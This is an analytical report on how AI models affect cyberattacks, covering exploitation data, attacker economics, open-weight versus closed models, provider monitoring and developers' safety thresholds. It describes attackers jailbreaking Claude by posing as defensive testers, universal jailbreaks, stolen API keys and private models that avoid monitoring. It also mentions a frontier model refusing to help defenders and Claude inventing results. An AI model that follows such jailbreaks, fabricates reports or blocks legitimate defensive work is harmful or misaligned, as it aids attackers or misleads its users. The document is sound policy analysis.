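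The two numbers are not closely comparable, because more than a third of the 2025 additions were older flaws and CISA also lists flaws rated less than critical. *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, gives a better comparison because it covers only newly disclosed flaws with severity scores of 7 to 10 out of 10. Rapid7 confirmed that 146 of these were exploited in 2025, which is about 0.8% of them and twice as many as in 2024.

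There is decent evidence that attackers' time matters. Xiao and colleagues say that a shortage of reverse-engineering expertise has historically held up exploit writing more than any other step in an n-day campaign. Verizon found that attackers tend to abandon flaws. After 30 days without recorded exploitation, the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the following month falls by roughly half. It halves again by 90 days and once more by about nine months. Verizon thinks this fits with attackers being able to build exploits and scan for only a limited number of flaws at once.

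But a shortage of exploit code can't fully explain why attackers are known to have used so few flaws. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025, while its list of flaws known to have been used contains only about 420 from that year. Much of the recent growth in exploits came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work or was misleading. But even if only one in ten of the 10,480 flaws had working code, attackers would have had about 1,000 to choose from, more than twice as many as they are known to have used.

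A second explanation is that most flaws are useless in practice. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, points out that some serious flaws work only in a laboratory and others only for an attacker who is already on the machine. A severity rating describes how bad a successful attack would be, not how many reachable systems have the flaw. AI doesn't change that much, since writing an exploit faster doesn't make a vulnerable machine reachable from the internet. Elze also notes that AI could make some of these flaws more useful to an intruder who is already inside.

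Attackers may also already have enough flaws to exploit. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, guesses that opportunistic attackers aren't asking models for new flaws because years-old ones still keep them "well fed". Verizon's data support this. Of the 1,526 flaws in CISA's catalogue in February 2026, 991 showed signs of exploitation during the previous year, and attackers were exploiting nearly half of those almost every day. Four-fifths of the flaws exploited almost daily dated from before 2024.

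(Some exploitation also goes unseen, so the true share of flaws in use must be higher than 1%. It would have to be many times higher to change the picture.)

Limited time probably explains why attackers neglect some flaws that are reachable and worth using. The total of 4,000 critical flaws is a poor guide to how many they neglect for this reason, because it includes flaws that nobody can reach or that offer nothing an older flaw doesn't, and AI would do little to make those more useful to attackers. Flaws that AI finds don't seem unusually attractive so far. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. But that count stops at the end of June, when GLM-5.2 had been out for only two weeks.

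### What different attackers lack

Opportunistic attackers scan the internet for vulnerable machines, whoever owns them. Skill is seldom the obstacle, because the older vulnerabilities they favour in CISA's catalogue have well-known exploits. Access is seldom the obstacle either, because organisations patch slowly. Attackers run short of time to follow up each success. A scan may find hundreds of vulnerable machines, and somebody has to work out what each one is, whether it holds anything valuable and how to make money from it. AI can do much of that sorting, and even a model well short of the frontier can recognise an accounting server.

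Many opportunists avoid the last part by selling the access. SecurityWeek reported that in the cases Mandiant studied, the median time between the first break-in and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A delay that short usually means the first group's software installs the second group's tools automatically.

Ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them, are often the buyers. They can also get in with passwords. Verizon checked ransomware victims against known credential leaks and found that 73% had one within the year. For half of those, a leak had come to light in the 95 days before the group named the victim. Leaks are so common that this doesn't prove the attackers used a leaked password, but it does show how often one was available.

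Getting paid is harder. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay in 2025, up from 65%, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Groups have responded by trying to make recovery impossible, and Mandiant describes them attacking backups and the systems that control logins and virtual machines. This takes hours of skilled work inside an unfamiliar network, and a capable model could do some of it, but AI can't make a company with good offline backups pay.

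Elze says the average ransomware crew needs access rather than elegance, which seems right. The most ambitious groups also use flaws that vendors don't yet know about. Attackers used the Oracle flaw in Mandiant's top three for a mass extortion campaign under the Cl0p gang's name, and they apparently had it before Oracle did. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware first came to light because attackers were already using them. Those new flaws were few, but each can expose many large companies at once. A group that works this way needs help finding flaws and would benefit from a model close to the frontier.

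A state service with a chosen target can't switch to an easier one. The hardest things for it to get are an unnoticed way into that particular network and time to look around inside. Espionage intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 cases lasted a median of 122 days before discovery, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Money and staff are less of a problem, and a government can buy the skill it lacks. Of the 42 zero-days from 2025 that Google could attribute, 18 were definitely or probably attributed to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spying tools, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026).

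AI can help a state service find zero-days, as long as its model keeps up with the defenders' models. But state services also use easier methods when they can. The suspected Chinese groups that used the SAP flaw after April had a published fix to work from, and Mandiant saw several espionage groups break into service providers to reach their customers. The same agency may therefore need a frontier model for some targets and no AI for others.

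### When no AI is needed

Some attacks don't require an AI model, such as logging in to a modem that still has its factory password or exploiting an old flaw with working code downloaded from the internet. An open-weight model that can carry out such attacks is "good enough" in a sense, but it may add very little to the danger.

Weak passwords and excessive permissions account for a lot of real exposure. Verizon looked at these problems in the cloud accounts of companies' suppliers and found that resolving half of them took almost eight months. Once inside, intruders increasingly use the same kind of remote-support software that a company's own technicians use, which requires no special programming.

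The best evidence on what attackers ask AI for supports the same conclusion. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 people or groups it had taken action against for misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. It sorted their requests using a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and Verizon counted how many known malicious or security-testing tools already used each technique. The median was 55 tools, and less than 2.5% of the requests involved a technique with at most one known tool. Most of these attackers were using Claude to do things that existing software could already do.

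The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught using a closed model, and nobody has an equivalent record for people running open-weight models on their own computers. Still, Mandiant reached a similar conclusion from the victims' side. It saw attackers increasingly using AI, especially early in an attack, but did not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

### Victims who weren't worth the trouble

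Many small companies, clinics and households are easy to break into but escape attack because skilled criminals have more worthwhile targets. The usual reply to the argument about existing tools is that AI removes this protection by letting attackers use the same techniques faster and against victims who previously weren't worth the labour.

In an invented example, a criminal sees a 30% chance that a small firm will pay $10,000, so the attack is worth $3,000 on average. The 30% is close to the share of victims who pay in Verizon's data. If the attack takes $4,000 of a skilled intruder's time, the criminal leaves the firm alone. If a model cuts the labour cost to $1,000, the firm becomes worth attacking, although the criminal has learned no new technique. A large company that might pay $140,000 was worth attacking either way, so AI changes the decision only for the smaller victim.

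The example also shows where the reply can fail. If negotiating with the victim and laundering the money cost another $2,500 per victim, the total comes to $3,500 even with the model's help, and the small firm is again not worth attacking. Cheap intrusions would lead to far more victims only if the rest of the business also became cheaper, or if criminals found ways to profit without negotiating, such as emptying accounts directly.

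Phishing is an early test because AI has been good at writing messages for years. It accounted for 44% of the entry techniques for which the 793 Claude users sought help. Yet its share of the breaches Verizon studied was 16% in both of the last two years, and Verizon suspects that better-written messages haven't fooled organisations more often. This is weak evidence against the reply, since phishing could have grown at the same rate as other breaches and kept the same share. Verizon's data also leaves out fraud against individuals, where fluent messages in the victim's language may help criminals most.

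Whether a model changes the economics of cyberattacks depends on how much supervision it needs. An attacker who has to check every step saves little, even if the model can describe every technique. To make small victims worth attacking, a model has to run most of the attack unattended and adapt when a network isn't laid out as expected. That is harder than helping an expert with one exploit. But the model doesn't have to succeed every time, and it can use flaws that have been public for years.

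## Why an attacker may prefer a weaker model

Test scores usually measure what a model can do without obstacles. An attacker also has to get the model to comply, pay for it and avoid drawing attention, so a model with a lower score can be more useful.

Scores for closed models can be especially misleading. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. Under those conditions, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. But the public can use Opus 4.8 only with those safeguards on. If they lower its score by more than about 44%, to below 21.4%, GLM-5.2 becomes the better tool for building exploits.

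### Hiding from the provider

Soon after GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the model was more dangerous than a stronger one on a company's servers because attackers could use it privately. Until then, attackers who wanted a capable AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) had to use a closed service, where they had to keep setting up fake accounts and coax the model into helping. The provider also logged what they did, so anyone who later uncovered an attack could learn the attackers' methods, goals and targets from the log. Saxe thinks this risk was serious enough to limit attackers' use of AI agents.

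In Saxe's view, GLM-5.2 removed the risk because it was the first open-weight model widely regarded as good enough for such long tasks, and attackers could run it on their own machines. If so, attackers may prefer a model that is nearly as good as a frontier model but leaves no records with anyone else.

When an attacker runs a model privately, no AI provider sees the requests. The targeted company loses the chance of a warning from the provider, and investigators lose the provider's log of the requests. The company can still spot strange logins and traffic on its own network, so Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin went too far when he told Axios that an attacker could operate with "zero visibility to any provider or defender" (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*).

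### What a run costs

The best price comparison comes from AISI's tests in July 2026. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated company network.

| Model | 100-million-token run | Average cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
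| Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The last column compares Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, on tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it cautions that real costs may differ.

Saving $39 on a run hardly matters to a ransomware group that hopes for a payment of $140,000. It matters more to an attacker who tries many small targets and expects most attempts to fail. One run against each of 1,000 firms would cost $85,000 on either Opus model, $46,000 on GLM-5.2 and $1,190 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. But cheap attempts are useful only if some of them work, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far into AISI's network than Opus 4.5 did. If a model always gets stuck at the same step, it won't help that an attacker can run it about 71 times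 for the price of one Opus run.

Some attackers pay nothing for closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who steal API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, and run their attacks at the customer's expense. Switching to a private open-weight model would raise these criminals' costs.

### Models that refuse

SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI considered GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in ability, and anyone who couldn't get around Opus 4.7's refusals couldn't use it for those tasks.

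CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, and publicly known tricks for getting past refusals did little to change its answers and often made them less detailed. CAISI treats these results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

Refusals can also hinder defenders. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that when attackers broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company turned to GLM-5.2, a weaker model, after a commercial frontier model refused to help. An attacker may choose a weaker model for the same reason.

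Closed models don't always refuse when they should. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit Far.ai had found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", tricks that work across many kinds of forbidden requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak after learning of it. An attacker who depends on that jailbreak may lose it mid-campaign, whereas a downloaded model keeps behaving the same way.

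### Hardware and hosting

Attackers who want complete privacy need serious equipment. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). Stored at one byte each, they take up 750 gigabytes. Saxe estimates that eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips could run the model. At 141 gigabytes of memory each, they provide about 1,130 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on. CAISI ran this one-byte version on rented H200s and newer chips. To check that the compression hadn't done much harm, it reproduced Z.ai's published results on two tests.

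Saxe expects smaller versions to reduce the cost further. But the strongest open-weight models can be much larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI launched in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 20 H200s, and running the model would take more. Governments and successful ransomware groups can afford to buy or rent such machines. Most novices would find even the eight-chip setup expensive and hard to run.

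They would also be running a less dependable model. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, ran GLM-5.2 on its own systems. It found the model comparable to Opus 4.6 on short technical tasks but less reliable, and weaker at long sequences of steps.

An attacker who pays a hosting company per request avoids the hardware problem but loses much of the privacy, because the host receives every request, including any details of the target. A commenter on Saxe's essay raised this objection and added that large models are still difficult to set up. The risk may be small in practice, since no provider stopped Ament and colleagues from using GLM-5.3 to build their Firefox exploits.

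A log also harms an attacker only if somebody acts on it. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because the companies behind those models, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, don't report criminal use of their products. A Chinese state group may therefore have little to fear from a Chinese provider's logs, and could get most of the benefit Saxe describes without buying hardware.

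Saxe predicts that criminals will start selling access to open-weight models on the black market, as they already sell stolen passwords and malicious software. Customers would have to trust the sellers, who might cheat them. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their account credentials.

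### Attackers who used closed models anyway

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write them. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The group had persuaded Claude to help by posing as security professionals doing defensive tests.

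The group suffered the consequence that Saxe describes. Over ten days, Anthropic traced the campaign, banned the accounts, and notified the victims and the authorities. In November, it published an account of each phase of the operation.

Many others took the same risk. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. This dataset overlaps with the one Anthropic gave Verizon. Four-fifths of the account holders had misused Claude Code. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

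Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 include a Russian espionage operator who targeted more than 20 organisations and a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One of the group's automated searches found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group used Claude even though monitoring could expose these flaws, and a zero-day loses most of its value once the product's maker learns about it.

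Stolen keys reduce an attacker's risk of being identified, because the provider's records point to the key's owner. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Another criminal wanted the strongest model available and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet, but failed each time.

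### Attackers who chose open-weight models

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used a DeepSeek model to run attacks on organisations in Asia. The hacker had also set up four other Chinese models. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the hacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex only a little, apparently to compare them with the alternatives. The campaign had limited impact.

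Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5. TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, but it said DeepSeek was popular because it performed well and was easy to customise. The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), reporting the same findings, adds that hackers chose DeepSeek over the more capable Kimi K3 because DeepSeek's safeguards were looser.

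This is the clearest example of attackers choosing a weaker model when they could have had a stronger one. TeamT5's reasons, which also include low cost, have more to do with convenience than with secrecy, so they support Saxe's conclusion better than the monitoring argument behind it. Kimi K3 was also only weeks old at the time, so some hackers may not have switched yet. Besides Chinese models, Chinese attackers use ChatGPT and Claude Code where those are useful, according to a Japanese summary, BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026).

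### Does monitoring deter attackers?

The 2025 espionage campaign is only weak evidence against Saxe, because the group had few good alternatives to Claude. In AISI's internal tests, the open-weight models of that period were six to ten months behind closed ones. Claude sometimes invented results or reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output, and a weaker model would probably have needed more checking. Saxe's argument is about what attackers would do once they had a model like GLM-5.2, which came out about nine months after Anthropic shut the campaign down.

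A fairer test would be whether attackers left Claude after June 2026. Anthropic's cases can't show whether they did, because the company chose the most notable ones from an eight-month period and didn't try to measure how common each kind of misuse was.

The public record also overrepresents cases that AI companies can see. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on the espionage campaign that it could see only how Claude was used. Suppose that 1,000 attackers use closed models and another 1,000 run open-weight models privately. If providers catch 30% of the first group and investigators identify 3% of the second, the public record will contain 300 cases with closed models and only 30 with open-weight ones. Attackers would appear to strongly prefer closed models even though they had no preference.

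Those percentages are invented, but real cases show that identifying a private model can depend on luck. Researchers got a close look at the DeepSeek operation because its AI agent accidentally put its own files on a public server, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. After AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, the security firm that analysed the attack could not determine which model the agents had used, according to Lee.

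Monitoring doesn't deter every attacker, and those it fails to deter include some state-linked groups with valuable secrets. Nobody knows how many attackers it has kept away, and Saxe claimed only that it limited them. Lack of skill may limit many criminals more. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could talk GLM-5.2 into helping, but that they weren't yet able to use AI at the scale they wanted.

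The estimated head start of L − m months assumes that attackers wait for a model they can download. An attacker who was willing to risk monitoring, and could get past the safeguards, could have used Opus 4.6 as soon as it went on sale in February 2026, four months before GLM-5.2 appeared. Defenders had no head start on anything that attacker could get Opus 4.6 to do. Anthropic made this much harder with Mythos Preview by restricting it to selected defenders, so an attacker would have had to steal access or wait for an open-weight model.

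## Where developers and governments have drawn the line

AI developers have published rules on how capable a model can become before they must protect it better or hold it back. These rules are the closest thing to official thresholds for hacking ability. But developers wrote them with disasters in mind, so a model can be useful to many criminals without reaching any of the thresholds.

### The companies' written thresholds

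OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of hacking capability. A model reaches one of them, "High", if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems whose owners have taken some care to secure them) or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks. The framework requires OpenAI to have strong safeguards before it releases a High model.

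OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" if it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. At this level OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, even if it does not plan to release the model.

OpenAI doesn't name an attacker at either level, although for biological weapons it defines the High level by what a "novice" could do with the model's help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives a better idea of which attackers the company has in mind, because it distinguishes sustained campaigns of espionage, coercion or disruption from phishing, password theft and "opportunistic ransomware". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions "significantly lowering the barriers to entry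 for malicious actors", but as a way of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks.

The harm OpenAI wants to prevent is also very large: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the median ransom in Verizon's data, about $140,000, criminals would have to collect more than 700,000 payments to reach even $100 billion. Victims lose more than the ransom, but a model could still help a gang extort hundreds of companies without causing harm near the scale that OpenAI's levels cover.

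Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one capability level for hacking. A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough extra help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google doesn't specify who the attackers are, what they attack or how much the model does alone. In April 2026 it introduced a lower tier, for significant but not severe harm, and applied it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to the risk of models escaping human control, but not to hacking. A lower tier for hacking could have covered the extortion of ordinary companies. Google has left open the possibility of adding tiers for other risks.

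The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one for AI that automates research. None covers hacking, and Anthropic (2026) mentions no plan to add a hacking threshold in the change history it published up to May. The policy is only part of Anthropic's approach to safety, and the company still restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. But outsiders can't use the policy to predict which future model Anthropic would restrict for the same reason.

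| Level | Attacker | Target | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not named, but the threat model is sustained campaigns | Reasonably hardened systems, or flaws that matter in real attacks | Automates whole operations, or the finding and exploiting of flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not named | Hardened systems, including many critical ones | Works without human help, or from a general goal |
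| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Not named | Not named | Not specified |
| Anthropic | No hacking threshold in the policy | | |

A model that reaches one of OpenAI's or Google's levels doesn't drop below it when a rival releases an equally good model. Google measures how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI defines its levels by what the model can do. It chose which kinds of risk to track partly by asking whether people could already cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021. Developers consider other companies' models only later, when deciding how much protection their own models need.

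### Does GLM-5.2 count as "High"?

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High at its release in February 2026. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on narrow hacking tasks. This suggests that GLM-5.2 might also be a High model, but results on narrow tasks alone don't establish that.

OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but was taking precautions because it couldn't rule this out. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was less careful and called it the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reported that OpenAI was already planning in December 2025 as though each new model could be High. So even if GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex in every respect, that would show only that GLM-5.2 might be High.

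In explaining its uncertainty, OpenAI said it had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each took three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack at scale or avoid detection. It used a different test for each skill. One was a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, another used real flaws in web applications, and the third had the model attack 15 simulated networks.

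GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, but OpenAI calls this "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The model passed 12 of the 15 networks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. A network counted as a pass if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, and the networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. One of the three networks it failed required it to evade detection software. It also failed every challenge in Irregular's separate test of multi-stage operations under realistic constraints.

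Models on either side of the High threshold can also score almost the same. OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex wasn't consistent enough to be rated High. On the web-application test, which is meant to measure consistency, it scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three runs at each, the gap is about three runs out of 102. OpenAI also considered other evidence, but a gap that small would be a poor reason to rate one model High and not the other.

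GLM-5.2 did worse on AISI's simulated networks, where a model has to combine many skills and recover from mistakes. Its results on narrow tasks matter more under OpenAI's definition, because a model can qualify as High just by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. But OpenAI's study of past attacks suggests that severe harm in those cases also required all three skills.

However, attackers could train GLM-5.2 further for hacking. OpenAI's framework suggests doing this when testing a model whose weights OpenAI plans to publish, but AISI didn't do it with GLM-5.2.

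So the evidence doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is High, but it doesn't clearly rule that out either, and a developer that followed OpenAI's precautionary practice might still have treated it as High. The case for rating GLM-5.3 High is stronger, because Ament and colleagues used it to build working attacks on Firefox. That is much closer to automating the exploitation of flaws than a good score on short tasks is.

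The Critical level is far more demanding. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had only recently become public. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

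OpenAI's rule is to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It paused parts of the work on Astra, strengthened the model's protections and released it on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework, but OpenAI judged Astra by the existing definition of Critical.

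### Comparing a new model with existing ones

A developer can also ask how much a new model adds to what people already have. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, as an attacker might. To make it better at hacking, they had it practise on puzzles in an environment where it could write and run code. They then compared the resulting model with other models, both closed and open-weight.

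The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already placed below High, on the same tests, so it probably isn't High either. This inference is safer than the one about GLM-5.2, because matching a model that might be High is weak evidence. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results.

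The comparison with o3 measured gpt-oss against a fixed level of capability. Comparing a model only with other open-weight models sets no fixed limit, because each release raises the baseline for the next. In a hypothetical example, attackers need a model that scores 60, the best open-weight model scores 50, and developers consider a release acceptable if it beats the best existing open-weight model by no more than three points. Four developers then release models that score 53, 56, 59 and 62, in that order. Each release passes the test, but the fourth exceeds the score attackers need.

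If the developer knows that attackers need 60 points, a supporter of comparative tests could fairly say that the fourth release should have failed, since it added only three points of ability but a great deal of risk. In practice, nobody knows how many points attackers need, and the number differs between attackers. Each release may therefore be good enough for a few more kinds of attacker, so the added risk looks small each time while the total keeps growing.

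### Should only the added risk count?

The best argument for comparing a new model with those already public is that withholding it protects nobody if attackers can download one that is just as good. Withholding it also deprives hospitals, banks and researchers of a tool they could run privately. Google accepts this reasoning and thinks that releasing one of its own models would probably add little risk if similarly capable models are already public with few protections.

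An earlier version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026, partly because, it argued, a careful developer that paused alone could let those with the weakest protections set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models.

This defence works well when a similar open-weight model is already available. If GLM-5.3 is already on thousands of computers, another open-weight model with the same abilities gives attackers little except perhaps a lower price. The defence is weaker when a developer compares an open-weight model with a closed one, because two models with equal scores can add very different amounts of risk. OpenAI could monitor people who used o3 and ban them, but it has no such control over copies of gpt-oss.

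A developer can also justify publishing a model by saying that a rival's is nearly as good, and the rival can later give the same reason for its next release. OpenAI tries to prevent this by limiting when it may relax its safeguards in response to a competitor. It must confirm that the competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that relaxing its own wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. A developer of open-weight models would struggle to meet the last condition, because users can remove any protections it builds in.

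Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If comparison with other developers is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive can't approve the risk report without the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These rules make it harder to hide a rise in total risk that comes from small increases, but they don't limit the total.

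A release like GLM-5.3 could therefore give closed developers a reason to relax their protections. OpenAI instead tightened its protections with Astra, which came out within days of GLM-5.3's weights. OpenAI reported that when testers tried to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Restricting a model by name

The US government's clearest intervention in 2026 was an order to suspend access to one model, Mythos 5. In June officials were still debating how Anthropic should release Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. GLM-5.2 had just come out, and OpenAI had just made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive. Axios reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI offered it only to people it had vetted, but the example shows that a restriction on one company's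 model can quickly fail to cover an equally capable one.

Anthropic's June forecast used a broader-sounding term, "Mythos-class", which doesn't specify which models qualify. A regulator who wanted to use the term would have to choose a test and a minimum score. Kimi K3 could qualify or not depending on the test, because it did much better on a simulated company network than at building exploits.

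Orders of this kind can't affect weights that people have already downloaded. Axios reported that by August the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models.

### Why Z.ai waited two weeks

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai said the two-week delay was because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, and that it would use the time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls.

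The company also presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders, arguing that an open world needs "an open shield". According to Axios, the company said GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in Linux and in widely used VMware and Apache software, and that over 1,000 of the flaws were high or critical severity. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

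Z.ai acted on much the same concern as OpenAI did with Astra, but it set a release date, and Axios mentions no level of ability that would have stopped the release. Two weeks was long enough to test the model and find more flaws, but most organisations would need longer to finish installing the fixes.

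## The ability to turn a published fix into an exploit

OpenAI and Google based their thresholds on severe harm, and neither set a separate threshold for attacks on flaws that already have a fix. These attacks need less skill than most because somebody else has already found the flaw. They also matter more while defenders have a head start, when defenders publish unusually many fixes.

### How a fix gives the flaw away

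An attacker can locate a flaw by comparing the code from before and after its fix. Suppose the old version accepted file names of any length and the new one rejects names of more than 255 characters. The attacker can guess that long names caused the flaw and see which part of the program handled them badly. Without the fix, the attacker might have had to search millions of lines of code.

After guessing the flaw, the attacker still has to build a proof of concept and then an exploit. Modern browsers and operating systems have several layers of protection meant to stop an attacker who can crash a program from taking control of it. Few people could do this work, and it took them a long time. Xiao and colleagues recall that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a notorious 2023 flaw, took about two weeks to appear. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. An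 organisation that installed its updates within two or three weeks was therefore ahead of most attackers.

The way software is developed determines when outsiders first see a fix. In *How to fix a bug in a fix*, Silvanovich (2026) lists the usual stages: checking the report, writing the patch, testing it, getting approval from partners such as mobile carriers, delivering it to users, and activating it, often with a restart. Silvanovich works at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The makers of a closed product can keep the fix private until delivery. In an open project such as Firefox, the patch is already public during testing and approval, so that time is also part of the patch gap.

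Open-source projects try to make their security fixes hard to spot. Mozilla labels them as ordinary improvements and leaves out details of the flaw, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. Braun and Kerschbaumer, who work on Firefox's security, write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) that Mozilla also restricts access to the matching bug reports until most users have the update. An attacker therefore has to find the few security fixes among many other changes, then work out what was wrong without an explanation.

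### Causing a crash and taking control

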